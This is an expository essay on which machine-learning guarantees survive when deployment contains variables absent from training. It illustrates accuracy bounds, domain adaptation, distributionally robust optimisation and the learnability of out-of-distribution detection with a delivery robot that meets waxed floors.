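# Which guarantees survive when a deployed environment contains features absent from the training data

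## What does it mean for a feature to be absent from the training data?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs fit them. Once deployed, the model handles cases that nobody had collected. Most formal results about how well it will do there assume that the deployment cases come from the same source as the training cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that this assumption rarely holds in practice. For example, a self-driving car may meet driving conditions that its training data lacked, or a medical-image classifier may move to a hospital with different patients and protocols.

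*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) lists what conventional studies hold fixed: the set of possible labels, the measurements that describe each case, the source of the data and the objective. Zhou's example is a model that diagnoses forest diseases from sensor signals. An invasive pest can bring a disease for which the model has no label. The available measurements change as sensor batteries run out and new sensors come online. A model built on summer signals also has to work in winter. Engineers could try to generate artificial examples of such changes in advance, but only if they know or can estimate what will change.

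A model can test well even when its training data lack features it will encounter in deployment. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a vision system for stream insects that was trained on 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds and reached about 90% accuracy. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. When the researchers tried to separate new kinds from the 54 known ones, the error rate was 20% at the threshold where mistaking new kinds for known ones was as common as the reverse. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until someone dealt with the new kinds.

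### A robot and a waxed floor

For example, a delivery robot might photograph the floor ahead and cross if the floor looks dry. It was trained on dry floors and wet floors, but none were waxed. In deployment, 95% of floors resemble the training floors and the other 5% are dry and waxed. The wax is harmless in world 1 but makes the floor slippery in world 2.

The camera matters as well. In case A it records the gloss of the wax, which differs from the shine of water. In case B it does not record the gloss, so a waxed dry floor gives the same image as a plain dry one.

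Wax is a *variable* (or *factor*), a way in which situations can differ. A *feature* is a quantity that a system measures or computes from its input and can use in a decision, such as the brightness of a patch of the image. People who say that a feature was absent from the training data usually mean a variable. A variable that matters to the outcome but is not recorded by the system's features is an *unrepresented variable*. In world 2, wax is an unrepresented variable in case B and may be one in case A. The pixels in case A record the gloss, but the model turns each image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its *representation*, before making a decision, and that list may not preserve the gloss.

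The training data are identical in world 1 and world 2, because the training floors had no wax that could help or harm anyone.

### Distributions and supports

A *distribution* specifies how probable each possible input is, and its *support* is the set of inputs that it can produce. Garov and Chaudhuri write D_in for the distribution behind the training data and D_out for a second one that appears only in deployment. Deployment then draws from a mixture,

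(1 − α) D_in + α D_out,

where α is the share of new cases, 0.05 for the robot. An input drawn from D_out is *out-of-distribution*.

An out-of-distribution input need not look unusual. In case A, no training floor could have produced an image with that gloss, so the supports of D_in and D_out are disjoint. In case B, waxed floors are also absent from the training data, but every image of a waxed floor could have come from a plain dry floor, so the support of D_out lies inside the support of D_in.

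Two standard terms, which Zhou also uses, describe what changes. Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a rainy month brings more wet floors. Under *concept drift*, the relation itself changes. Case B in world 2 has the form of concept drift because an image that never preceded a slip in training now sometimes does. The physics of floors is the same, but a variable that was constant during training now varies, and the camera does not record it.

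### Four kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of absent feature is a new value of a known variable, such as a puddle deeper than any in training. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of an agent whose world model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km and that then encounters one that flies 51 km. This is technically a novelty but probably has no consequences. Larger departures do cause errors. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to predict factors such as size and colour from images, withholding some values of those factors from training. When a factor took a value outside the training distribution, the models tended to predict one from the range they had already seen, such as medium for a large object. They still predicted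 the other factors fairly accurately as long as only one factor was out of range.

The absent feature can also be a new combination of known values. For example, the training data might contain wet tiles and dry wood, but the deployed system encounters wet wood. Such gaps are unavoidable because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives are missing even from LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. Pairs like "melted apple" rarely or never occur.

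For combinations, though, Uselis and colleagues prove a positive result. If the representation is *linearly factored*, meaning that the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square, then two observed combinations per value are enough for perfect generalization to all the rest. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairs would do. A trained model may not have such a representation. In their experiments, more images of the same pairs did not help, but a wider variety of values and pairs did. The large pretrained models they tested, including DINO and CLIP, scored above chance on unseen pairs but well below perfect. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) has a similar result for models that generate data. With d factors, a number of training environments proportional to d can be enough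 for on the order of 2^d unseen combinations. Both results require every ingredient to have varied somewhere in training, so neither applies to wax, which never varied.

A *novel class* is a category with no labelled examples in training, like the new forest disease or COVID in chest X-rays when it first appeared. An ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these", so it gives the new case one of the old labels. A novel class need not involve a new variable, since an unfamiliar insect could be a new mixture of known colours and leg lengths.

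The remaining case is a new variable, such as wax thickness, which was zero on every training floor and is now a fraction of a millimetre. Formally, this is also just a new value, but the training data contain less evidence about it. The training floors varied in wetness, so the data include examples of what wetness looks like and what it does, and at least a trend to extend to deeper puddles. There is no such trend for wax, because its thickness never varied.

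New variables fall into two cases, both illustrated by the robot's camera. In case A, the sensors record the variable, but training gave the model no reason to use it. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings, which the classifier still labels "elephant" because wings play no part in distinguishing elephants from the other known classes. In case B, the sensors do not record the variable at all. Something similar can happen within the training set. Zhou points out that examples of a new class are sometimes mistaken for a known class and labeled as such, because the available features cannot distinguish the two.

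In case A, engineers can fix the problem by photographing waxed floors, labeling the photographs and retraining. In case B, more photographs won't help, and the robot needs another sensor or other information, such as the cleaning schedule. A novelty detector, a program that flags unusual inputs, could flag the feature only in case A, because in case B the input shows no sign of it.

Some papers use similar terms for an easier problem. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables, uses *feature shift* to mean that columns appear or disappear between training and testing. Performance often drops badly, but anyone can see that a column has gone, whereas Case B has no such sign.

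Other classifications describe what has changed in the world instead of what is missing from the training data. SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, arrived at eight types of novelty. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with chess. Extra columns on the board are a novelty of objects, and captured pieces that re-enter the game after a delay are a novelty of events. Such a scheme is useful for designing tests, but it does not establish whether a given system could notice the change.

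### Possible, known and modelled universes

Dietterich describes the situation as a set of nested regions. The outermost is the *possible universe*, which contains everything that could turn up and is presumably unbounded. Inside it is the *known universe*, the part the designer knows about, and inside that is the *modelled universe*, the part the system's features and concepts can represent. The innermost region is the space of problems that the task requires. In a narrow AI system the two innermost regions coincide, because training produces only the features needed to separate the known classes.

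A waxed floor belongs to the known universe, since the robot's designers have surely walked on one, but lies outside the modelled universe. A floor coating that nobody has invented yet belongs only to the possible universe. The difference matters in practice because someone could have included wax in the test conditions, but not the coating. For the robot, the two are much the same. Both are what *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) calls *unknown unknowns*, aspects of the world that the system's models do not capture. The known unknowns, by contrast, are those the system can reason about explicitly.

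For large language models and similar systems trained on very broad data, Dietterich draws the modelled universe as nearly identical to the known one, but cautions that what these systems have learned may be unreliable. Such broad training could make case A much rarer, since data from much of the internet probably includes glossy floors and the word "wax". It does little for case B, because general knowledge about wax does not add gloss to an image that lacks it.

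### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) separates what the sensors record from what the model does with the recording, which the nested regions do not. In this framework, the state of the world w is a list of d′ numbers. A *perceptual operator* P, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, turns w into an observation x = P(w) with d numbers, where d is at most d′. The agent has access only to x. From x and its current internal state, it computes a new internal state and an action. Some internal states may be reserved for "this is new".

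Novelty can then occur at three levels. A state is a *world novelty* if its dissimilarity to every world state experienced so far exceeds a threshold:

min D_w(w, w_new) > δ_w, taken over all past states w.

An *observation novelty* meets the same condition, but with a dissimilarity D_o that compares states only after P has been applied to them. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent cannot match to any ordinary internal state, or that puts the agent in an internal state reserved for novelty. Only an observer with full access to the world and its history can be certain that something is a world novelty.

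If D_w accounts for the floor's coating, a waxed floor is a world novelty in both cases. In case B, the operator P discards the wax, so there is no observation novelty, and Boult and colleagues call the result *imperceptible*. In case A, there is an observation novelty. If the robot still treats the floor as an ordinary dry one, the novelty is *ignored*.

The framework uses a separate measure, *regret*, to assess whether the novelty does harm. Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. Crossing a waxed floor carries no regret in world 1 and substantial regret in world 2. Boult and colleagues compute regret separately for the world and for the observations because the two can differ, as in case B. If most dry-looking floors are safe, crossing may be the best decision based on the image alone, in which case regret relative to the observation is zero even if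 the robot falls.

Their worked example is CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole by pushing left or right. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of the push, but the agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers changed the hidden quantities without updating the agent's internal model. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or push strength did not hurt its performance, but a steady sideways force did. Changing the push strength and adding the sideways force both made the agent's predictions of the next observation measurably worse, so a novelty can be detectable and still harmless. Holder and colleagues similarly report from SAIL-ON that how well agents performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it.

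CartPole also shows that a sequence of observations can contain evidence of a variable that no individual observation includes. The robot's wheels would register a slip, but only once it was already on the floor, so case B concerns what the robot can measure before moving onto it.

| | World 1: wax is harmless | World 2: wax is slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: the camera records the gloss | New images; the robot can safely ignore the gloss | New images; a robot that ignores the gloss slips |
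| Case B: the camera does not record it | Familiar images; the robot crosses safely | Familiar images; the robot crosses and slips |

A robot that abstains from crossing any floor that looks unfamiliar avoids the slips in case A of world 2 but wastes time in case A of world 1. The rule has no effect in case B.

### What a guarantee consists of

A *guarantee* is a proved statement that a quantity stays within a bound whenever certain assumptions hold. Suppose the robot handles 1,000 test floors without a slip. The quantity is the probability p of a slip on a floor, and the assumption is that the test floors and all later floors are independent draws from one distribution. If p were 0.3% or more, the chance of 1,000 floors without a slip would be at most 0.997^1000, just under 5%. So, with 95% confidence, p is below 0.3%. In world 2 the robot may still slip on as many as one floor in twenty.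 This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the later floors don't satisfy its assumption.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the same point about a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. That record supports inferring a low failure rate under the same operating conditions, but the inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They propose instead a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to an explicit *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The difficulty then lies in the world model, which they require to cover every potential future effect relevant to safety. A world model that omits wax fails that requirement in world 2.

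Engineers who verify hardware and software have long used a similar scheme. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe its three inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The environment model can deliberately allow more behaviour than will ever occur, so that a proof covers things nobody expects. But they argue that for a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables such a model needs. They propose finding assumptions about the environment that are sufficient to guarantee the property and that the system can check while it runs. "No floor ahead has wax on it" could be such an assumption in case A, if somebody thought to write it down, but in case B the robot has no means of checking it.

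## Why do accuracy guarantees lapse when a new variable matters?

Suppose the delivery robot must label every floor "safe" or "slippery". In case A it can see the gloss, so it can treat waxed floors differently. Let a be the share of waxed floors that it labels safe. Waxed floors make up 5% of deployment, so the robot mislabels (1 − a) × 5% of all floors in world 1, where wax is harmless, and a × 5% in world 2, where wax is slippery. These error rates add up to 5% whatever a is, so at least one of them is 2.5% or more. The robot can't use the training data to choose a, because the data are identical in both worlds. A rule that ignores wax has a = 1, so it makes no extra errors in world 1 but mislabels 5% of all floors in world 2.

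Tossing a coin on each waxed floor would give 2.5% in both worlds, the best possible worst case. In case B, the robot cannot tell a waxed floor from a plain dry one, so it would have to toss a coin for every floor that looks dry and would get about half of the plain dry floors wrong.

Photographs from the deployment site do not help either, unless someone labels them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a general version of the argument for a learner that also receives unlabelled deployment inputs. They construct two labellings that both fit the training data but disagree on every deployment input. Any classifier's errors under the two labellings then add to 1. So for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a labelling under which the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The same reasoning gives the robot's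 2.5%, which is half of the 5% of floors on which the two worlds disagree.

### How few possibilities are enough

*No free lunch* theorems lead to a similar conclusion by counting. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions that assign one of k labels to each of n inputs. After a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit, and at each unseen input they split evenly among the k labels. In their example, the inputs and labels run from 0 to 18, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits and predicts f(0) = 0. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taken modulo 19, fits equally well and predicts f(0) = 9. Most people prefer the first, but that preference (an *inductive bias*) does not come from the three data points. Earlier learning problems cannot justify it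 on their own either, because the same count applies to a sequence of problems.

An engineer could fairly rule out most of those functions as bizarre, since floors do not behave like random functions, but even a short list of sensible candidates can contain two that the training data cannot separate. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers any three different yes/no rules over infinitely many inputs. At least two of the three must agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no amount of data will separate the pair. The rules "wax is harmless" and "wax is slippery" agree in this way on unwaxed floors.

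Yang and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the training distribution can produce every input and the list of candidate rules is finite, a large enough training sample achieves any desired accuracy with high probability, even under a different deployment distribution. The guarantee therefore depends on whether training can produce the inputs on which the remaining candidate rules disagree.

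### The bound for identically distributed data

The basic accuracy guarantee in learning theory concerns a set H of candidate rules and n independent training examples. If H is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(|H|/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 2.2 percentage points. With a million examples it is about 0.2.

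"True error" here means error on the distribution that produced the training examples, and the robot's deployment floors come from a different one. The inequality is still correct for unwaxed floors, but neither side of it includes error on waxed floors. Collecting more of the same data therefore tightens the bound on error for unwaxed floors without bounding the robot's error in deployment.

### Importance weighting

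If deployment merely has more wet floors than training did, engineers can correct for the difference by giving more weight to training examples with wet floors. Let p(x) be the density of input x in training and q(x) its density in deployment. Weighting each training example by q(x)/p(x) makes the average training loss match the expected deployment loss. This *importance weighting* assumes covariate shift, meaning that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, and requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is.

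In case A, the ratio is 0.95 on every familiar image but undefined on waxed floors, where p(x) is zero. A robot that errs on 1% of familiar floors therefore gets a weighted error estimate of 0.95%, which leaves out the waxed floors that make up the other 5% of deployment. In world 2, a rule that ignores wax errs on all of those floors, so its true error is 5.95%.

A few waxed floors in training make the ratio finite, but not very useful. If one training floor in 100,000 had wax, its weight would be 0.05/0.00001 = 5,000. A sample of 100,000 floors would contain no waxed floor with probability 37%, and otherwise one or two examples would dominate the estimate. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that finite-sample bounds for importance weighting require the average squared weight to be finite, which often fails in practice. Here that average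 is finite but about 250, compared with 1 when nothing has shifted. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) relaxes the conditions on large weights and estimates ratios that have no upper limit, but the ratio still has to exist. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, weight both training and test examples because the usual methods can perform poorly when the supports differ.

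In case B the weights look fine. If half the training floors were dry and half wet, dry-looking floors get weight 1.05 and wet ones 0.95. This time the covariate shift assumption fails. In world 2, about 9.5% of the dry-looking deployment floors are slippery (5 out of every 52.5), while none were in training. The weighted estimate of the error rate for the rule "dry-looking floors are safe" is therefore zero, but the true rate across all deployment floors is 5%.

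Reweighting can also make a good classifier worse. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs. In one, ordinary training gets every deployment case wrong and reweighting gets almost all of them right. In the other, the results are reversed. Only the deployment labels differ, so the learner has no way to tell whether to reweight.

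### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took a different approach and bounded the target (deployment) error without assuming that the two labelling rules are the same. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for every rule h in H is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S is the error on the training distribution S and ε_T is the error on the deployment distribution T. The distance d depends only on inputs, and is twice the largest difference between S and T in how often any two rules in H disagree. Engineers can estimate it without labels, in practice by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single rule h* in H achieves. It is small when one rule can do well on both distributions, and estimating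 it requires deployment labels.

All three terms are easy to work out for the robot. Suppose again that half the training floors were dry, and take a rule that ignores wax and makes no errors on the training floors.

| | ½ d | λ in world 1 | λ in world 2 | Actual error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in H can use the gloss | 5% | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Rules in H cannot use the gloss | 2.5% | 0 | 5% | 5% |

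When the rules can use the gloss, H contains a rule that is right about wax in either world, so λ is zero. The new variable then raises only the distance, which an engineer could detect from unlabelled photographs. If the rules cannot use the gloss, the distance shrinks and λ grows. An engineer who assumes that λ is negligible would then report an error bound of 2.5%, but the robot's error in world 2 would be twice that.

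This is a problem for methods that adjust a representation until training and deployment inputs look alike. If the adjustment discards the gloss, it worsens the term that engineers cannot measure, even as the measurable term improves.

The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues show that, even under covariate shift, no algorithm can guarantee accuracy from a small distance alone or a small λ alone. Their construction places training inputs on the odd multiples of a tiny step and deployment inputs on the even multiples. The two sets interleave so finely that simple rules hardly distinguish them. Covariate shift holds trivially because the sets share no input on which the labels could disagree. The same is true of the waxed floors in case A, where an unchanged relation between image and outcome is compatible with both worlds.

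### Robust optimisation

Engineers who do not know the deployment distribution can prepare for many at once. *Distributionally robust optimisation* picks the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss across an *ambiguity set*, typically all distributions within some radius of the training data. The guarantee holds for every distribution in the set, so its usefulness depends on which distributions the set includes.

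Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the options in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the new distribution Q of log(dQ/dP), where P is the reference distribution. It is infinite whenever Q gives any probability to something that has zero probability under P. In case A, a set of any finite radius therefore excludes a deployment with 5% waxed floors, or even 0.001%. The Pearson χ² divergence behaves the same way. In case B, the images already occur under P, but the pair "dry-looking floor, slip" does not, so world 2 is also outside the set.

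Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, does allow new inputs. A radius of 0.05 around the training distribution includes both of the robot's worlds. If the robot errs on 1% of training floors, its worst-case error rate in that set is 6%. However, Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that again excludes anything the reference distribution cannot produce.

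The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between any two points. New inputs are allowed if they are close to old ones under the point-to-point distance that the engineer chose. In case A, a faint gloss changes few pixels, so a modest radius covers images of waxed floors, but it may not cover their outcomes. If the engineer makes the distance from "safe" to "slippery" infinite, each shifted image keeps its old label, and the guarantee applies only to world 1. In case B, a waxed floor is at distance zero from a plain one, so only a change of label could represent the wax. If the engineer instead set the distance between labels to a finite value c, a radius of 0.05c would cover world 2, but choosing that radius requires knowing roughly how many floors will have a new outcome.

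Results on real data have been mixed at best. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites earlier findings that robust optimisation and related methods were ineffective against real-world shifts in tabular data.

### Certified radii

A robustness certificate for an input x gives a radius r such that the classifier's output is the same for every input within distance r of x. In *randomized smoothing*, the program adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, classifies them, and takes a vote. If the winning class has probability at least p > 1/2, then r = σ Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is about 1.16.

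The certificate guarantees that the robot's label stays the same within a certain radius, whether or not that label is correct. If a waxed floor lies within the radius of a plain dry floor that the robot labels safe, the certificate proves that the robot will label the waxed floor safe too. That label is wrong in world 2, where the waxed floor is unsafe.

Larger changes fall outside the radius. *TSS* (2020) points out that transformations which preserve an image's meaning usually change the pixels by far more than classical smoothing can certify. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by shaping the noise to match how similar training images vary. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, long in directions where the neighbours of x differ a lot and short where they hardly differ. On a task of recognising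 smiles in photographs, with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92%, against 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the test used only 100 images, and the same σ does not mean the same amount of noise in the two methods. For a variable that never varied in training, this approach narrows the region instead. If gloss has its own direction in image space, the neighbours do not differ along it, so the region has almost no width there.

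### Invariance across environments

One way to address this problem is to train in several *environments*, such as different buildings, and keep only the relations that hold in all of them. A relation that holds in many buildings might well hold in a new one. The best-known method of this kind, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a representation Φ for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

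The reply adds the assumption, stated formally in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), that the expected outcome given Φ(x) is the same in all environments that could occur, not only in the training ones. Data can test this only for the training buildings. If none of them had waxed floors, "dry-looking floors are safe" is invariant across all of them in both world 1 and world 2.

Even the right representation would not guarantee accuracy. In case A of world 2, it would have to include gloss, but the training data do not define the expected outcome for a glossy floor. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes this point about environments whose supports do not overlap, and suggests assuming some structure, such as linearity, to extend the relation. But a linear model needs a coefficient for gloss, and every value fits the training data equally well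 because gloss was zero on every training floor.

Even when the relevant variables do vary, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a linear setting the number of training environments must grow in proportion to the number of features that change between them. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome and whose average differs between environments. In its example, the outcome rises with the input inside each environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data learned that it falls. IRM and two other methods designed for shifts produced the same error. Adding a measured variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions. For the robot in case B, the cleaning schedule could be such a variable.

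Other assumptions do support extrapolation. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error rates well outside the training region for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values on a small region determine them elsewhere. Using the method requires knowing roughly where the test inputs will lie, and its training inputs vary in every coordinate. Training floors with between 0 and 0.1 mm of wax might therefore support a prediction for 0.2 mm if slipperiness is that smooth, but training floors that all had no wax would not. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, show that the errors left over after fitting a model can reveal how the outcome depends on an unobserved cause, but only if that cause varies while the engineers collect data.

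### What survives without knowing what wax does

One bound holds in both worlds and in both cases. If a share q of deployment situations is new and the rest come from the training distribution, then

deployment error ≤ (1 − q) × err + q,

where err is the error on familiar situations. The proof is simply that the error on new situations cannot exceed 100%. With err = 1% and q = 5%, the bound is 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%, exactly the error of the wax-ignoring rule in world 2. Yang and colleagues give the version for a learner that makes no errors on what it has seen, whose error is then at most the probability of the unseen region. They need no assumption about the set of candidate rules.

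The training data contain no new situations, so they cannot show how common such situations will be in deployment, which is the quantity q. In case A, someone could estimate q by counting glossy floors in unlabelled deployment photographs. In case B, photographs would not help, and the estimate has to come from another source, such as cleaning records. The value of q can also change overnight if the building hires a new cleaning company. Under further assumptions, it is possible to estimate how often new outcomes occur, and a robot that may abstain need not make an error on every new floor. Without a value for q, however, the error bound is 100%.

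Even a known q is of little use when a single error is ruinous. If M is the largest possible loss on one floor, the same argument gives

expected loss ≤ (1 − q) × (expected loss on familiar floors) + q × M.

Suppose a fall at the top of a staircase could do $1 million of damage. With q = 5%, the second term is $50,000 per floor. Reducing that term to $1 requires a q of at most one in a million. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 million consecutive floors with nothing new, and someone who could recognise when a floor did have something new. If the loss has no upper limit, the bound is infinite for every q above zero.

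## When can unfamiliar inputs provably be detected?

If the robot could recognise floors with something new on them, it could stop in front of them without anyone needing to know what wax does, so a detector faces the same problem in Worlds 1 and 2. This problem is hard because the detector has to learn to tell new floors from familiar ones using only examples of familiar floors.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat this as a learning problem. Call a pair of distributions, D_in for familiar inputs and D_out for new ones, a *scenario*. The learner receives a sample from D_in and produces a rule that accepts or flags each later input. If a share α of later inputs is new, the rule's error is

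(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate,

where the miss rate is the share of new inputs that the rule accepts. (In the full version, the rule must also classify the familiar inputs correctly.)

Detection is *learnable* for a list of scenarios and a set H of candidate rules if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule in H as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every scenario on the list. Ordinary learning theory does not need such a list because the training sample comes from the same distribution as later inputs. In detection, the sample contains nothing from D_out, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so every guarantee depends on which scenarios the engineer can rule out.

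### Overlapping supports

Familiar data contain no information about α, so a detector has to work for every value of it. Fang and colleagues show that this is possible only if

lowest error = (1 − α) × lowest false-alarm rate + α × lowest miss rate

for every α. On the left, a single rule has to do both jobs. On the right, each minimum may come from a different rule. A rule that accepts everything has no false alarms, and a rule that flags everything has no misses. If H contains both, the right-hand side is zero, so H must also contain rules that make almost no errors of either kind.

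Case B fails this condition. Suppose again that half the training floors were dry and half wet. A rule that accepts dry-looking floors misses all the waxed ones, so its error is α. A rule that flags dry-looking floors raises a false alarm on half of all familiar floors, so its error is (1 − α)/2. The lower error is 5% when α is 5% and 25% when α is 50%, but the condition requires zero. Flagging is the better choice when α is above 1/3, but the robot cannot determine from its training data whether it is.

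The same thing happens whenever familiar and new inputs overlap and H contains a good rule for each kind of error separately. Fang and colleagues conclude that if the list includes every scenario, detection is not learnable for any H that contains at least two different detectors.

AUROC doesn't depend on α, since it only compares random new inputs with random familiar ones. But measuring performance by AUROC doesn't make detection learnable. If two of the available scoring functions rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no algorithm can approach the best AUROC in every scenario, because the right order depends on D_out.

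### Disjoint supports

In case A, no familiar floor has the gloss of wax, so a perfect detector exists, but the learner still has to find it. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable across all scenarios with disjoint supports if H has limited complexity, contains for any given input a rule that flags it, and contains rules that accept infinitely many inputs. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

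If there are finitely many possible inputs, a detector can accept those it has seen and flag the rest, and eventually it will have seen nearly all the familiar ones. This is little help in practice, because the number of possible images from a camera with 10,000 pixels and 256 grey levels has more than 24,000 digits. H must also be enormous. With one familiar class, it must contain every possible rule except perhaps the one that flags everything.

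A more practical positive result applies when the list contains finitely many familiar distributions, much as an engineer has only a few datasets. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule in H is nearly the best against every D_out that the list pairs with it. An engineer can meet this condition by narrowing the list of possible novelties, but the guarantee then covers only the novelties still on the list. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

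Their impossibility proof for disjoint supports relies on the limits of H. Garov and Chaudhuri remove those limits by letting the detector accept any set of points whatsoever. They also distinguish two kinds of learnability:

- Detection is *uniformly learnable* if some number of training examples, fixed in advance, is enough for a given error and confidence in every scenario on the list.
- It is *non-uniformly learnable* if the algorithm may keep drawing examples until it decides to stop. It must stop eventually and reach the same accuracy, but the number of examples can depend on the scenario.

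Uniform learnability lets engineers know before they start how many floors to photograph, whereas non-uniform learnability guarantees only that some number will be enough.

Disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. Suppose the camera measures only brightness, from 0 to 1, and familiar floors are spread evenly over that range. In a second scenario, familiar floors skip a tiny gap around 0.37, and every new floor has brightness exactly 0.37. The supports are disjoint, but if the gap is a millionth wide, 1,000 floors from the first scenario would also avoid it with 99.9% probability. The gap could be anywhere, so a detector that reliably catches new floors has to flag almost every brightness it hasn't seen, most of which belong to familiar floors.

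Garov and Chaudhuri calculate that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some scenario. For α = 5%, this is 4.75%, compared with 5% for a rule that never flags anything.

The construction also refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work. The conjecture was, roughly, that detection is learnable if H is simple enough for ordinary learning and contains a near-optimal detector for each scenario. The counterexample uses a very simple set of rules, each of which accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1.

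### A known gap, a smooth density or a convex region

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious procedure. Take every scenario on the list that could have produced the training sample S, and accept only the points that none of them treats as possibly new:

accepted set = ⋂ (complement of the support of D_out), over all scenarios whose familiar support contains S.

If the true scenario is on the list, this detector never misses a new input. It may raise many false alarms, though. If the engineer assumes only that the supports are disjoint, any point outside the sample could be new, so the detector accepts the training points and nothing else. Stronger assumptions rule out more scenarios and so enlarge the accepted set. Garov and Chaudhuri work out the consequences, in some cases with a variation of the procedure:

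| Assumption | What the detector accepts | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Only the training points | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between the supports | Everything within τ of a training point | Yes | If the familiar region is bounded |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density for familiar or new inputs | Small regions around training points, or only densely filled regions | Yes | If the familiar region is bounded |
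| Disjoint supports and a convex familiar region | Everything between training points | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Everything between training points | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even if the region is bounded |

The gap is the easiest assumption to use. If every new image differs from every familiar one by more than τ, a detector that flags any image farther than τ from all training images will never miss a new one. Its false alarms become rarer as training images fill the familiar region.

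To turn this into a sample size, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the familiar region into cubes so small that one training point is enough to accept its whole cube. If R is the largest distance between two familiar inputs and n is the number of measurements, the number of cubes M is less than (2√n R/τ)^n. A sample of

N = (M/ε) ln(M/ε)

then keeps the false-alarm rate below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For two measurements, a region ten times as wide as the gap and ε = 1%, M is at most 800 and N is about 900,000. For ten measurements, N is nearly 5 × 10²¹. As a worst-case promise about photographs, the bound is useless.

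If there is no known limit on how many separate patches make up the familiar region, no fixed sample size guarantees detection. When there are twice as many equally likely patches as training examples, at least half of the patches contain no example, and the learner can't tell them from patches of new inputs.

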